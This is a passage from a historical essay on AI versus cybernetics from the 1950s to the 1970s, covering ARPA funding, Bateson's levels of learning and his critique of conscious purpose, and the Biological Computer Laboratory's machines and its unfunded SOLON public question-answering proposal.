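An engineer would throw the first copy away, but a cybernetician might learn more from comparing the two, because they show how a tiny difference grows into a settled pattern of behavior. Without a goal chosen in advance, though, neither copy is wrong, and there are no errors to reduce. The network's one advantage is that nobody had to describe a stripe. That matters more for faces and spoken words, which people have never managed to describe adequately. Haigh points out that "AI" now refers almost exclusively to neural networks that train on large sets of data. However, these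 networks run on digital computers, and their makers give them a stated goal and a test.

Asaro attributes the decline of analog machines by the late 1960s largely to the difficulty of copying them. A laboratory that wanted to extend another's work on a special device first had to spend several months building one, and its copy might behave quite differently, as the second stripe machine does. Researchers could send a program on tape to any laboratory with a similar computer. If a procedure is a method that another team can follow, a program on tape is close to ideal. Business and government had meanwhile paid to make digital computers cheaper and more reliable, and by the end of the decade most researchers could use one. Analog machines still had the advantage that experimenters could handle them directly.

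This explains why researchers changed their tools better than it explains why cybernetics shrank. The stripe network is just 18 numbers and a rule for updating them, so a computer can run it easily. Some neural network researchers were already using computer simulations in the late 1950s, and within ten years simulations dominated the conferences on self-organizing systems and bionics. Cyberneticians could have switched too. The department that housed the BCL also ran the laboratory that built ILLIAC, an early high-speed digital computer. Yet Asaro writes that when von Foerster gave up building machines, he turned to the theory of observing systems instead of digital computers. That fits Heylighen and Joslyn's complaint that the second-order authors abandoned modelling, although a shortage of money may also have influenced his choice.

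### What ARPA paid for

AI research stayed small for several years. In William Aspray's *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989), McCarthy recalls that in 1958 he and Minsky met Jerome Wiesner, who directed MIT's electronics laboratory, in a hallway and asked him for a room, a keypunch and two programmers. Wiesner also offered them six graduate students. IBM made a good start in AI after Dartmouth but closed down the work in 1959, allegedly in part because the idea of machines as smart as people was bad for its image.

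AI funding grew sharply after 1962, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, opened an office for computing research. The office's first head was the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who had argued that the military was building large command-and-control systems without supporting the basic science. At MIT, ARPA paid for Project MAC, which worked on letting many people share one computer. The National Research Council puts the project's budget at $2.3 million a year and says that about a third went to AI, with few specific objectives. That third was roughly $770,000 a year, about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant.

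The council gives no dollar figure for Stanford, where McCarthy moved in 1962. He told Aspray that Licklider hesitated to fund him because the two had been close at the engineering firm BBN, but then gave him a small contract. McCarthy soon wanted a bigger computer, and got one that he said cost about 30 man-years of work. In 1965 ARPA raised Stanford's allocation, and the laboratory upgraded its machines and started five large team projects. The same ARPA contract, SD-183, appears on Stanford's June 1969 proposal for continued funding and in Earnest's *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford*, so ARPA funded the laboratory steadily.

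ARPA also demanded little. McCarthy said that once the money came, ARPA "never criticized or attempted to influence what we did with it". He thought American AI would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade the physicists, biologists and engineers who advised the National Science Foundation. In a second column, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Haigh repeats an estimate that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. He adds that this was little compared with spending on other military computing, such as air defence, and calls the founders "brilliant boondogglers".

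Cyberneticians also benefited from the Cold War. The Navy and the Air Force paid for much of the BCL's early work. Umpleby recalls that in the early 1960s some American officials worried about a "cybernetics gap", because the Soviet government was funding the field generously, hoping to use it to run a planned economy. Because of this worry, a Washington lunch club with members from the CIA, IBM and the Atomic Energy Commission founded the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964, and the National Science Foundation helped it start a journal. But the society never had a patron like Licklider, who could fund a laboratory for years without asking for a particular result.

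### The cuts of 1973 and 1974

If money alone decided the outcome, AI should have shrunk when its funders lost patience. Its leaders had provoked that impatience with overconfident predictions. In 1960, Simon said that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years", but nothing close to that was in sight by the early 1970s.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field, and his survey appeared in 1973. McCarthy, reviewing it, wrote that it was meant to help the council decide on requests for support, but Haigh says the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. In the United States, ARPA had been growing impatient since about 1970, and a new law required it to show a direct military use for the research it funded. McCarthy remembered its officials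 asking, "What are you going to do for us now?" The agency moved funds out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute badly.

ARPA also ended a programme on speech, which shows that even in AI a method was in trouble without an agreed test of success. The agency had spent $3 million a year on the programme for five years. A system from Carnegie Mellon University came closest to the targets, but nobody had fully settled at the outset how to test the results, and some of the agency's managers concluded that the programme had failed. When ARPA returned to speech in 1984, it agreed on the tests with the researchers beforehand, and successful techniques then spread quickly between groups.

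The leading American laboratories did not suffer much, however. The National Research Council says that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much", and Nilsson (2013), in *Conferences, Books, and Funding*, writes that support for basic research "waned a bit". McCarthy remembered that ARPA's doctrines changed far more than the work it supported, and that his laboratory never dropped robotics. In December 1974 the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory sent its *Proposal for Supplementary Capital Equipment Funding* to Licklider, who was back at ARPA, requesting another $130,000 for computer memory. Because AI's main centres kept most of their funding, the field's survival is weak evidence that a field can survive without it.

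Haigh has better evidence, from outside those centres. The AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, well into what many people call the first "AI winter", it had 3,500. The whole association grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Few of the AI group's new members can have worked in a laboratory with a large ARPA contract. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books through the 1970s, while "cybernetics" declined sharply.

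By then AI belonged to computer science departments, which had courses to teach and posts to fill whether or not a particular grant came through. Newell credited ARPA with nurturing AI and computer science as university fields, so military money spent in the 1960s may have protected AI in the 1970s. Glanville calls the loss of such money a major cause of the decline of cybernetics but doubts that it was the only one, and the comparison with AI supports that doubt. The American Society for Cybernetics usually had fewer than 400 members after its quarrels of the 1970s. Umpleby writes that American universities set up a few cybernetics programmes, but that these usually closed when their founders retired or died.

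## 1956 to 1972: Bateson's case against conscious purpose, and what it asked of technology

Gregory Bateson did not run a cybernetics programme. From 1949 to 1962 he worked as the "ethnologist" of a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, California, and he then studied dolphins, first in the Virgin Islands and from 1963 in Hawaii. In the foreword to his essays, he recalls that the Rockefeller Foundation gave him a grant to study paradoxes in communication but did not renew it after two years because its staff saw too few results. His team carried on without pay. A few days after the grant ended, while he was writing to Norbert Wiener for advice on where to find another, the team's best-known idea, the double bind, came together.

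In these years Bateson argued against much of what engineers do. He thought that people pursuing a goal see only the part of a circular system that serves it, which he called conscious purpose, and that modern tools let them do great damage as a result. If he was right, demanding engineering procedures from second-order cybernetics may be the same mistake, and the scarcity of such procedures would be partly a matter of principle.

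### One dolphin, four levels of learning

In 1964 Bateson extended the learning and deutero-learning of his wartime essay into a longer series, using Bertrand Russell's theory of logical types, which forbids treating a class as one of its own members. In Bateson's example, a rat that an experimenter punishes for touching one strange object learns to avoid that object but does not learn to stop exploring, because the purpose of exploring is to find out which objects hurt. Exploration is a class of actions, and what is true of one action need not be true of the class.

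Bateson numbered the levels of learning from zero to III, and a single animal can illustrate all of them. In the early 1960s, trainers at an oceanarium in Hawaii were showing audiences how to teach a new behaviour to a rough-toothed dolphin, which Bateson calls a porpoise. Zero learning is a response that trial and error no longer corrects. The dolphin comes for her fish every time she hears the whistle that means food. In Learning I, she corrects her choice among possible acts. She happens to raise her head, hears the whistle and gets a fish, and after three rounds she has learned that raising her head brings a fish.

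Learning II changes the set of alternatives she chooses from. At the next show, the trainer wants to demonstrate the method with a different behaviour, so he stops rewarding her for raising her head and eventually rewards a flap of the tail. At the show after that, tail flaps get no reward. In time she learns that each show will reward a different behaviour from the last one.

Learning III would change rules of that kind. The dolphin would have to recognise that working out what the trainer wants is only one way of dealing with trainers, and become able to choose whether to use it. Bateson doubted that any mammal except a human could do this. He thought people sometimes managed it in psychotherapy or religious conversion, and that some who tried ended up psychotic.

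The evidence for the jump to Learning II is less clear than Bateson's story suggests. The trainers repeated the sequence with a second, untrained dolphin, Hou, and recorded the sessions. By Bateson's account, Hou spent fourteen sessions mostly repeating whatever had last earned a fish. Before the fifteenth she seemed excited, and then she produced eight striking behaviours, four of them never before seen in her species. Pryor and Chase (2014), in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*, place the burst on the sixteenth day and say that Hou's behaviour stayed within the normal range for her species. It was the first dolphin, Malia, who did things the trainers had never seen. Karen Pryor was the first author of the original report, so her account is probably the better one.

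The dolphins' inventiveness may have a more ordinary explanation, since animals vary their behaviour more when a reward stops coming. Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, re-examined the 1969 report and questioned whether the trainers had reinforced novelty as such. But both dolphins kept inventing new behaviours after the experiment ended, which is hard to attribute to frustration at losing a reward.

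Trainers have since turned the discovery into a method. They mark each new movement with a whistle or a click and follow it with food. In one version they put a strange object in front of the animal and reward anything it does with it. Pryor and Chase say that dog trainers and zoo staff now use such techniques widely, and that the techniques can reduce the stress of a monotonous life in captivity. This is a procedure for something close to Learning II. Other people can follow its steps, and observers can check whether a movement is new. It is weak evidence against Böhlen and Sujarwo's claim, though, because the trainers made the original discovery by accident. Bateson's part was to take an interest and alert the Office of Naval Research, and a grant then paid for the repeat with Hou.

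Being in the wrong disturbed Hou so much that the trainers often broke their own rules and gave her fish she had not earned. Bateson compared her position to a double bind, which he had described in a 1956 paper with Don Jackson, Jay Haley and John Weakland. In a double bind, someone the victim depends on repeatedly forbids something on pain of punishment and contradicts the order at another level, often by tone or posture. The victim can neither point out the contradiction nor leave. In the paper's best-known case, a young man in hospital puts his arm round his mother. She stiffens, he takes his arm away, and she asks whether he no longer loves her.

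The four proposed that a childhood full of such moments could produce schizophrenia, and this has not stood up. Lumen Learning's *Readiness Check*, a page from a psychology course, calls the related theory of the "schizophrenogenic mother" deeply flawed. The four did not blame mothers alone, but they too looked for the cause in the family. (Family therapists later found uses for the double bind that did not depend on its explaining an illness.)

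Bateson's point about habits has lasted better. He held that Learning II is very hard to undo, because a person's habits of seeing shape the evidence that might correct them. A man who believes in magic does not give it up when a spell fails. Similarly, someone who expects the right action to solve every problem will respond to failure by trying another action, so planners do not come to doubt planning when their plans fail.

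### What purpose leaves out

Bateson applied this to whole civilisations in "Conscious Purpose versus Nature", a lecture to a London congress on the "Dialectics of Liberation". (His book dates the lecture to August 1968, but the congress met in July 1967.) He starts from three circular systems, the human individual, the society and the surrounding ecosystem, and says that each keeps its balance because its parts check one another. In an oak wood, for example, every species can produce more young than it needs to replace itself, so something must limit its numbers.

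Suppose the snails in a wood double every year and the thrushes eat half of them. A thousand snails become two thousand and then a thousand again. If somebody kills the thrushes, there will be 32,000 snails after five years, and they will keep increasing until something else stops them. If hunger stops them, the survivors will be half starved and the plants stripped. Bateson concluded that a healthy control responds to a signal that is harmless in itself. People breathe because carbon dioxide builds up, well before they run short of oxygen, and a diver who learns to ignore the carbon dioxide is in serious danger.

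Bateson next argues that consciousness can show a person only a small part of what goes on in the mind. He compares it to a television, which cannot display everything that happens inside the set because reporting on each additional circuit would take more circuits, and those would need reporting too. In his view, a person's purposes determine what becomes conscious. Somebody who wants D sees that B leads to C and C leads to D, and so does B. The chain may be accurate as far as it goes, but it is only an arc of a circle, and the person does not see how D affects B. His example is medicine, where doctors who had beaten polio moved the money and effort to cancer. He thought they had built up a bag of very good tricks but little understanding of the body as a whole.

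The television argument is logically sound, but the claim that purpose selects what reaches consciousness is a conjecture. Bateson admitted in 1968 that very little was known about how the selection works. A partial view is also not harmful in itself, since a thermostat registers only one temperature and still heats the house well.

Bateson argues in the lecture that conscious purpose does harm when combined with power. People have had purposes for at least a million years, but now they also have aircraft, weapons and pesticides, and can act on a partial view with enough force to upset the whole system. Organisations make this worse because colleagues expect a director in the boardroom to think only of the company's goals. When damage follows, everybody looks for someone to blame. In Bateson's parable, Adam stacks boxes to reach an apple, is delighted to discover planning, and keeps planning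 until the topsoil is gone. He then decides that God is vengeful.

Bateson's fullest example is DDT, which he described to a committee of the Hawaii state senate in March 1970. Its power to kill insects was discovered in 1939, and it promised bigger harvests and protected troops from malaria. By 1950 scientists knew that it was seriously toxic to many other animals. Bateson said the world had become addicted to DDT, because by then industry had committed itself to making it, insects were becoming immune, and the animals that ate the insects were dying.

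A small calculation shows how a sensible farmer gets into this position. Suppose a field holds 10,000 insects, ten of them immune, and each spraying kills 99% of the rest. About 100 ordinary insects and the ten immune ones survive the first spraying, and the farmer, judging by the number killed, is pleased. Suppose also that the birds have gone and the survivors multiply tenfold before each new spraying. After the second spraying, the immune insects outnumber the others ten to one. Once the survivors of the third have bred, the field has 10,000 insects again, nearly all immune. The farmer was right that spraying killed insects but missed how it changed the surviving population.

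Bateson was less reliable as a forecaster. He told the senators it was reasonably certain that all fish-eating birds were doomed, and the year before he had said that world famine was possible in the immediate future. No worldwide famine came, and eagles and ospreys recovered after the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. Their recovery also weakens part of his argument. Scientists found and measured the cause and persuaded a government to act, using conscious purpose to correct a mistake that conscious purpose had caused. But the correction took more than twenty years from the time the danger was known, and some damage cannot be undone after that long.

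### A week in Austria

In July 1968 Bateson chaired a week-long conference on "Effects of Conscious Purpose on Human Adaptation" at Burg Wartenstein in Austria, where he put the argument to other scholars, including Gordon Pask. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which supports anthropological research, sponsored the conference. Bateson's daughter, Mary Catherine Bateson, edited the proceedings as *Our Own Metaphor*.

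In his position paper, Bateson asks whether the information that passes through consciousness is good enough for people to adapt by. He treats this as a problem of joining systems together, and illustrates it with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the mallet is a live flamingo and the ball is a hedgehog. Alice cannot play properly because she and the flamingo do not understand each other. He also uses the example of Prohibition. Americans kept up their supply of alcohol by creating a new trade, bootlegging, and the police changed to deal with the bootleggers. When people proposed to end Prohibition, the bootleggers had an interest in keeping it, and possibly the police did too.

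The paper ends by suggesting that love, the arts, contact with animals and the natural world, and religion might correct the narrow view. None of these is a procedure, and Bateson did not present them as such. He called for research into how consciousness affects the rest of the mind but proposed no experiment. *Conscious Purpose in 2010* looks back at the position paper and finds it sounder than ever, because later ecological theory has shown how vulnerable ecosystems are to the unintended effects of human action. It also appeals to the biases of the brain's left hemisphere, which is more speculative support. Both kinds of evidence strengthen Bateson's warning, but neither supplies a method.

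### Computers and the rules of the game

Bateson had already described his worry about computers in "From Versailles to Cybernetics", a lecture at Sacramento State College in April 1966. He compared history to a thermostat and said that the important events are the ones that change its setting. He counted two in his lifetime, the Treaty of Versailles and the discovery of cybernetics.

Bateson said that several governments were using computers and game theory to choose their foreign policy. Officials worked out the rules of international rivalry, fed them in, and asked for the move least likely to lose. He saw two dangers in this. People who obey a computer feel less responsible than people who have made up their own minds. By obeying it, they also endorse the rules they gave it, and when the other side does the same, the rules become more and more rigid.

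Suppose two countries each choose whether to build missiles. If neither builds, each gets 3 points. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 1. The computer in each capital calculates that building scores higher whatever the other side does, so both build and each gets 1 point instead of 3. Each side's missiles then confirm what the other side entered into its computer.

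If a treaty brings in inspectors and a 2-point penalty for building, a country that builds alone scores 2, less than the 3 it would score if neither built. A country that builds against a builder scores −1, less than the 0 it would score by not building, so neither country builds. A computer can work this out just as easily if someone asks it to compare the two sets of rules. Bateson's complaint therefore applies more to the question officials give the computer than to the computer itself.

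Bateson made the same point with his levels of learning. The ideal player in von Neumann's theory of games always makes the best move on the information it has. Even if the move turns out badly, the player will repeat it when the same problem comes up again, since it made no mistake. Bateson classed this as zero learning. Changing the game requires a higher level of learning, which he wanted people to reach by using cybernetics. He described no machine that would help them, though in 1970 he allowed that a healthy civilisation might need computers if they maintained or increased its wisdom. He also warned in the Sacramento lecture that nobody knew what would follow from putting all government dossiers on computers.

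### The acrobat and the avenue

Bateson came closest to a design method in October 1970, at a five-day Wenner-Gren conference on "Restructuring the Ecology of a Great City", which he held to work with planners from New York mayor John Lindsay's office. He applied Ashby's idea of limits to whole civilisations, giving every variable an upper and a lower limit. He called a variable pressed against a limit "uptight". Because variables are linked, one that cannot move stops others from moving. He defined flexibility as "uncommitted potentiality for change", which a telephone exchange lacks when every line is busy.

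Some variables have to be flexible so that others can stay steady. An acrobat on a high wire keeps moving her arms to keep her balance, and if somebody ties them, she falls. *Encroaching flexibility*, an online essay about the idea, gives the example of breathing and heart rate, which change all the time so that the level of carbon dioxide in the blood can stay about the same. Bateson thought that laws often did the opposite, fixing the small details of behaviour and leaving the basic principles loose, which is like tying the acrobat's arms and giving her permission to fall. He also thought that unused flexibility tends to disappear because other parts of the system expand into it, so keeping it requires using it or restraining those parts.

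A planner applying this to traffic in Manhattan would first have to choose which statement must stay true. It could be that people can get to work, that an ambulance can reach any street in ten minutes (an invented figure), or that children can walk to school. These will sometimes conflict, and everything later depends on the choice, so she has to start with a guess. Bateson gives her a little help in an earlier version of his paper, printed in the magazine Radical Software. There he asks "flexibility for what?" and answers that the thing to protect is the passing on of culture, through the family, the school and the church. That answer would favour letting children walk to school, but many New Yorkers would disagree with it.

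If she chooses the ambulance, she next needs the limits. She can observe that an avenue jams above 2,000 cars an hour. But she could be certain of the lower limit, at which the shops can no longer get their goods, only by driving some shops out of business. Limits also change, for example when a subway strike affects how many people have to drive. Most of her limits will therefore be guesses too.

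The avenue carries 1,900 cars an hour and has room for 100 more, so one burst water main will stop everything, ambulances included. Widening the road to carry 2,500 would leave room for 600. But some people who used to take the train would then find driving tolerable, and after a few years the avenue would carry 2,400, leaving room for only 100 again. Bateson expected this, and named new roads among the measures that make an overcrowded society more comfortable but cause worse trouble later. He would advise protecting the spare capacity before anyone uses it. The city could limit traffic, as New York did in January 2025 when it began charging drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan. Or it could close the avenue to cars every Sunday, so that people stay in practice at managing without them.

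She still has to decide how much room to keep. Holding 200 places empty prevents 200 drivers from making their trip in every busy hour, to leave room for an emergency that may come twice a year. Bateson calls social flexibility as precious as oil or titanium and says that it needs a budget, which works by fractions, unlike a budget of money. But he gives no unit for it and shows no calculation.

The ambulance times at least give her a test of success, because she chose a single narrow goal, the kind of choice Bateson distrusted. If she had aimed at the health of the whole city, as he wanted, she would have had nothing definite to measure. Any procedure built on his ideas has this difficulty, since people can't check whether it works without a stated aim, and he thought the trouble began with stated aims.

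In the earlier version, published in *Radical Software*, Bateson admitted that he knew little about Manhattan and tried his theory on two books instead. In *The Uses of Disorder*, Richard Sennett recommended the rough and tumble of mixed neighbourhoods as a way of making people grow up. Bateson answered that flexibility is worth having only for the sake of something that it keeps steady. The architect Christopher Alexander had worked out, step by step, how to design an Indian village for 600 people. Bateson praised the technique but objected that it took the villagers' whole way of life as given and would perpetuate it, including its nonsense. The paper ends with more questions than he could answer and a request for help. He left this attempt to apply his theory out of the version in his book.

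### The objection, and the fault of haste

In a lecture of January 1970, Bateson offers one rule for finding the whole circuit. The boundary must not cut a pathway that the explanation needs. An explanation of how a blind man walks must include the man, his stick and the street, because information passes round all three. An explanation of how he eats his lunch does not need the stick. The rule works for behaviour that somebody can already see. In 1945 nobody could have used it to put a farm and the penguins of Antarctica in one system, because the pathway between them became known only when DDT was found in the penguins.

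By Bateson's own logic, a planner inside a society also cannot see the whole of it, just as no part of a mind can report on the whole mind. In the same lecture, he advised his audience to trust no policy decisions from people who had not yet made the new way of thinking a habit. He then admitted that he had not done so himself, because when he cut down a tree he still thought "Gregory Bateson" was cutting it down. Taken literally, his advice would disqualify everyone from making policy, including him.

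Choosing among harms is harder still. DDT killed birds and protected people from malaria. Bateson listed the growth of the world's population among the effects that made DDT dangerous, and elsewhere he called epidemics and famine the "age-old correctives" for too many people. He did not say that children should be left to die of malaria, but he gave health officers no way to weigh those children's lives against the birds when deciding whether to spray.

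Bateson replied to such demands that the hurry behind them was part of the problem. He told the London congress that emergencies make people plan over shorter periods and put expediency ahead of long-term wisdom. He told the senators that relieving symptoms is enough only when a disease will cure itself or is certain to kill. *Conscious Purpose in 2010* says that he subjected the desire to fix things at once to "a kind of Taoist double bind". After the New York conference he added that the ecological ideas in a plan matter more than the plan, and that planners should not win support with arguments that hide those ideas. He had told Mead something similar in 1942, that people learn from a planner's methods.

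The reply works well against the farmer who sprays again because the last spraying failed. It is much weaker where delay itself harms people, as it does with malaria. Bateson did not always follow it, either. His evidence in Hawaii supported a bill to create a state environmental office and a centre at the university, and the bill passed. He also thought that civilisation might have only twenty or thirty years before disaster, and a whole society would probably need at least as long to change its habits of thought as it took to ban one chemical.

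## 1958 to 1976: the Biological Computer Laboratory and the proposals nobody funded

While Bateson was arguing against conscious purpose, Heinz von Foerster was running a laboratory in an electrical engineering department, where he was expected to produce machines and reports. He had arrived in 1949 from Vienna, where he had earned his living half as a technician and half as a radio journalist. *A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller, 2000) describes him at that stage as an inventor and not strictly a scientist. He had submitted a dissertation in 1944 but received no doctorate, because he could not produce the proof of "Aryan" descent that the Nazi state demanded. At the University of Illinois he first directed a laboratory for electron tubes, which transistors were making obsolete. After a sabbatical studying the nervous system with McCulloch and Rosenblueth, he opened the BCL on 1 January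 1958.

Outside sponsors paid for nearly everything. Müller lists 25 grants and contracts up to 1974, 15 of them from the Air Force. The university covered so little that even a secretary's wages had to come out of research money, as Müller explains in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*. This left von Foerster free to hire people no other engineering department would have considered, such as the philosopher Gotthard Günther, but it also meant the laboratory could not survive for long without its sponsors.

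### Counting shapes on a table

For most of its first decade the BCL built machines. The best known was the Numarete, which Paul Weston, a physics student who had moved into electrical engineering, finished around 1960. It was a flat 12-by-12 grid of photocells with a number display. When someone laid opaque shapes on the grid, the display showed the count after about a fifth of a second. According to Asaro, the machine cost $1,200 to build and counted about as fast as a person.

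Asaro explains the counting by edges. Each circuit takes the readings of three neighbouring cells in a row, doubles the middle one and subtracts the other two. Suppose a row of eight cells reads 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 0, where 1 means covered. The row crosses a wide shape and a narrow one. Cell by cell, the circuits give −1, 1, 0, 1, −1, −1, 2 and −1. The positive results appear only at the edges of a shape. The wide shape contributes 1 at each end, and the narrow one contributes 2 from a single cell that is both of its ends. The positive results add up to 4, and since every shape has two edges, there are two shapes. (Asaro has the machine add all the results, but those cancel to zero, so the circuits would have to ignore the negative ones.)

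This gives the number of shapes in one row. To count the shapes on the whole surface, the machine must avoid counting a shape again in every row it covers. A caption that Asaro reproduces gives a rule, which is to add up the sizes of the changes in the number of edges from each row to the next and divide by four. This works for a square, whose rows have 0, 2, 2 and 0 edges. The changes are 2, 0 and 2, which add up to 4, so the rule gives one shape. But a U has 0, 4, 4, 2 and 0 edges from top to bottom. The changes are 4, 0, 2 and 2, which add up to 8, so the rule gives two shapes. It also gives two for a ring.

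Weston rejects the edge-counting explanation. In the interview *Kybernetik in Urbana* (2008), he told Jan Müggenburg and James Andrew Hutchinson that such a method was "manifestly flawed" and could not do much of what his machine did easily. The letter U supports his objection. At an exhibition in the state capital, passers-by tried to fool the Numarete by placing small objects inside the holes of larger ones, and it still counted correctly. By his account, all the cells under one shadow communicate and respond together. This suggests a simpler method, in which each covered cell passes a signal to its covered neighbours. The first cell the machine reads would then set off the whole shadow, and the machine would add one. A U would count as one because its shadow is connected, and a ring with a coin inside it would count as two. This method would also explain why operators had to reset the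 machine before every count.

Weston described the Numarete in the magazine *Electronics* in 1961, hoping that a manufacturer would find a use for it. Several engineers wrote to him, but none understood how it worked, and nothing came of it. The machine had clear inputs and was easy to test, since anyone can count the shapes by eye. But its method did not become a procedure that others could follow, because only Weston understood it. A historian who later studied the laboratory's papers gave an explanation that Weston says is wrong.

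It did make an excellent exhibit, and Weston and von Foerster took it to New York to show on national television, as Hutchinson recounts in *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world*. Von Foerster liked to say that the mathematician John von Neumann had been among those who tried to fool it, but von Neumann died in 1957, before the machine existed.

### A machine with no task, and an electronic ear

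Murray Babcock described his Adaptive Reorganizing Automaton in his 1960 doctoral thesis. Hutchinson writes that Babcock saw it as a tool for examining how systems function and as a step towards larger artificial ones. It did no practical job. Its connections grew stronger with use, like those in the stripe-reading network. It also had artificial neurons on McCulloch and Pitts's model and a component that sent out signals whenever activity elsewhere died down. Those signals were random because the other parts could have adapted to regular ones. An experimenter could plug the modules together in any arrangement, feed in a signal, and watch which paths grew stronger, a process that is usually too fast, too slow or too small to see in living tissue.

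If Babcock had given the automaton a job, its order would have come from him, and it would have been what Asaro calls "other-organized". The laboratory was interested in the machine because it organized itself, but this also meant that there was no task by which to judge its performance. Of the BCL's early machines, it came closest to the later theory of the observer. According to Asaro, the design allowed one automaton to take another's outputs as its inputs and alter them, so a pair could contain both an observer and something observed. Weston remembers that the parts available at the time could barely imitate even a naive model of a nerve cell.

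The Air Force, by contrast, sponsored the Dynamic Signal Analyzer because it wanted research on how the mammalian ear analyses sound. Engineers knew that a resonator precise enough to separate two tones close in pitch is slow to respond, yet people separate such tones both precisely and quickly. Babcock and his colleagues guessed that the ear manages this by comparing many places along its inner membrane at once.

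The method uses the same arithmetic as Asaro's edge detector. Suppose five neighbouring filters respond to a tone with strengths of 4, 7, 9, 7 and 4. The middle one barely stands out. If a circuit doubles each reading and subtracts its two neighbours, the three in the middle become 1, 4 and 1. The responses beside the peak fall from 78 to 25 per cent of its strength. The circuits all work at once, so the sharpening takes almost no time. No single filter has to be precise.

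The analyzer worked well and fast, and it led Babcock to later work on speech. The laboratory sent it to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, and Weston does not know what the base did with it. Asaro adds that, as he understands it, physiologists now explain the inner ear differently. Even if they are right, the analyzer did what its makers specified.

This was respectable first-order engineering from a small laboratory, but it had little to do with the social hopes of Mead and Bateson. The BCL also had practical projects outside electronics, including a study of white blood cells and a forecast of world population that, according to Müller, was more accurate than conventional demographic forecasts into the 1980s. But it did not set out to build adaptive systems for the public until about 1970, when its best-funded years were over. Lack of money cannot explain why it produced no social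 methods before then, because it had money and was using it for other work.

### A terminal for every citizen

Weston became convinced that recognising patterns would never lead to intelligence, because people interpret the same sight differently depending on their past experience. He turned to language. Von Foerster was moving in the same direction because he saw language as the glue that holds a society together. Between 1970 and 1972, they and a growing group of colleagues wrote proposals for a public question-answering system.

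"Toward Direct Access Intelligence Systems" went to the Air Force in 1970, which funded work under that title until September 1972. The larger plans went to the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of American research. "Toward Public Cognitive Computer Systems", dated October 1971, asked for money to plan the project. "Cognitive Technology: A Citizen-Society Problem Solving Interface", dated February 1972, asked for $917,841 over four years. That was about $229,000 a year, less than a third of what ARPA had given MIT's artificial intelligence researchers each year in the 1960s. The applicants included John Easley, a professor of teacher education, and the composer Herbert Brün.

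They began from the observation that any one person knows far less than a society as a whole. Terminals where people live and work would give access to a system called SOLON, presumably after the Athenian lawgiver. A citizen would type a question in ordinary English. The system would return the answer or a question that led towards it, and would add the citizen's question to its store of knowledge. Von Foerster wanted an interface that required neither the person nor the computers behind it to change.

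Hutchinson writes that the group hoped individual participation would help people identify and solve problems at a social level. Suppose a tenant types that her landlord has turned off the heating. The system asks whether her lease includes heating, and when she says it does, gives her the address of the office that handles such complaints. It also keeps her question, so if forty other tenants in the same street ask something similar that winter, anyone who looks can see that the problem is shared, which no tenant could tell from a single case.

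SOLON's users change what it contains, whereas a library keeps no record of its readers' questions. The users are therefore part of the system, which makes SOLON a second-order design in the strict sense. This also brings back the difficulty of the family that votes on the temperature. Forty questions may come from forty tenants with cold flats or from one angry tenant, and people who live far from a terminal ask nothing. Neither Müller nor Hutchinson mentions a plan for dealing with this, or a way to tell whether citizens were solving their problems better than before.

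Weston did have one working component. Programmers were already linking distant locations in a computer's memory by storing the address of one inside another. That is enough for chains and branching trees, but in ordinary life one fact may belong to many sets of facts at once. For his doctorate in 1970, Weston designed a structure he named the cylinder and tested it on a puzzle. In the cylinder, rings of storage cross vertical strands, and the program can link any crossing to any other.

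In the puzzle, Smith, Robinson and Jones are a train's engineer, fireman and brakeman, though not necessarily in that order. Three passengers have the same surnames. Mr Robinson lives in Detroit, and Mr Jones earns $2,000 a year. The brakeman earns $1,000 a year and lives halfway between Chicago and Detroit. His nearest neighbour is a passenger who earns three times as much as he does. The passenger who shares the brakeman's name lives in Chicago. Smith, the crew member, beat the fireman at billiards. Who is the engineer?

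The neighbour earns $3,000, so he is not Mr Jones, and he does not live in Detroit, so he is not Mr Robinson. He must be Mr Smith. That leaves Mr Jones as the passenger who lives in Chicago, so the brakeman is called Jones. Smith beat the fireman at billiards, so he is neither the fireman nor the brakeman, and must be the engineer.

Each step combines facts about place, pay and name that a simple list would keep apart. Weston's program found the solution in remarkably few steps, and it could answer other questions about the same people. But the puzzle contains every fact the program needs, in a fixed form, and has exactly one answer. If a tenant wrote that the radiators had been stone cold since Tuesday, the program would have to recognise a complaint about heating, and somebody would have to enter the local housing rules and keep them up to date. Weston thought a computer would need about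 as much complexity to represent a sentence like "See Spot run" as his puzzle contained.

### What the reviewers objected to

Müller found several anonymous reviews in von Foerster's papers. One reviewer, a specialist in the physiology of perception, wrote that laboratories equipped with the machines von Foerster proposed could not deal with even the known range of human perception and thought. This objection seems beside the point, because a public information service doesn't need a theory of human perception. It would be fair only if the proposal had promised such a theory, though a reader could easily have taken it that way, given the group's interest in "cognition".

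Another reviewer, apparently a computer expert, recommended a different programming language, which was a reasonable suggestion but not a reason to refuse funding. A third, whom Müller takes for a social scientist, doubted that a project mainly about the nature of cognition would be useful to society. This was the soundest objection, because the group had not shown how its interesting theory would help achieve its appealing aim. It had not explained, for example, how a better account of knowing would help a tenant find out where to complain.

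The harshest reviewer knew the work on language and learning at MIT, and called the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". That is not much of an argument, but the reviewer would also have known how narrow the successes of that work were in 1972. Terry Winograd's program at MIT, among the best in the world, could discuss a table of toy blocks in English and nothing else. When Müller asked him many years later, von Foerster said the chances of success had been "extremely good".

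Later history supports the reviewer on timing and von Foerster on the aim. Weston says much of what people can do with Google comes remarkably close to what the group had in mind. Four years and $917,841 would not have been enough to produce programs that hold a useful conversation on almost any subject. Those took about half a century, and they came from training on enormous quantities of text, with no hand-built structure like the cylinder.

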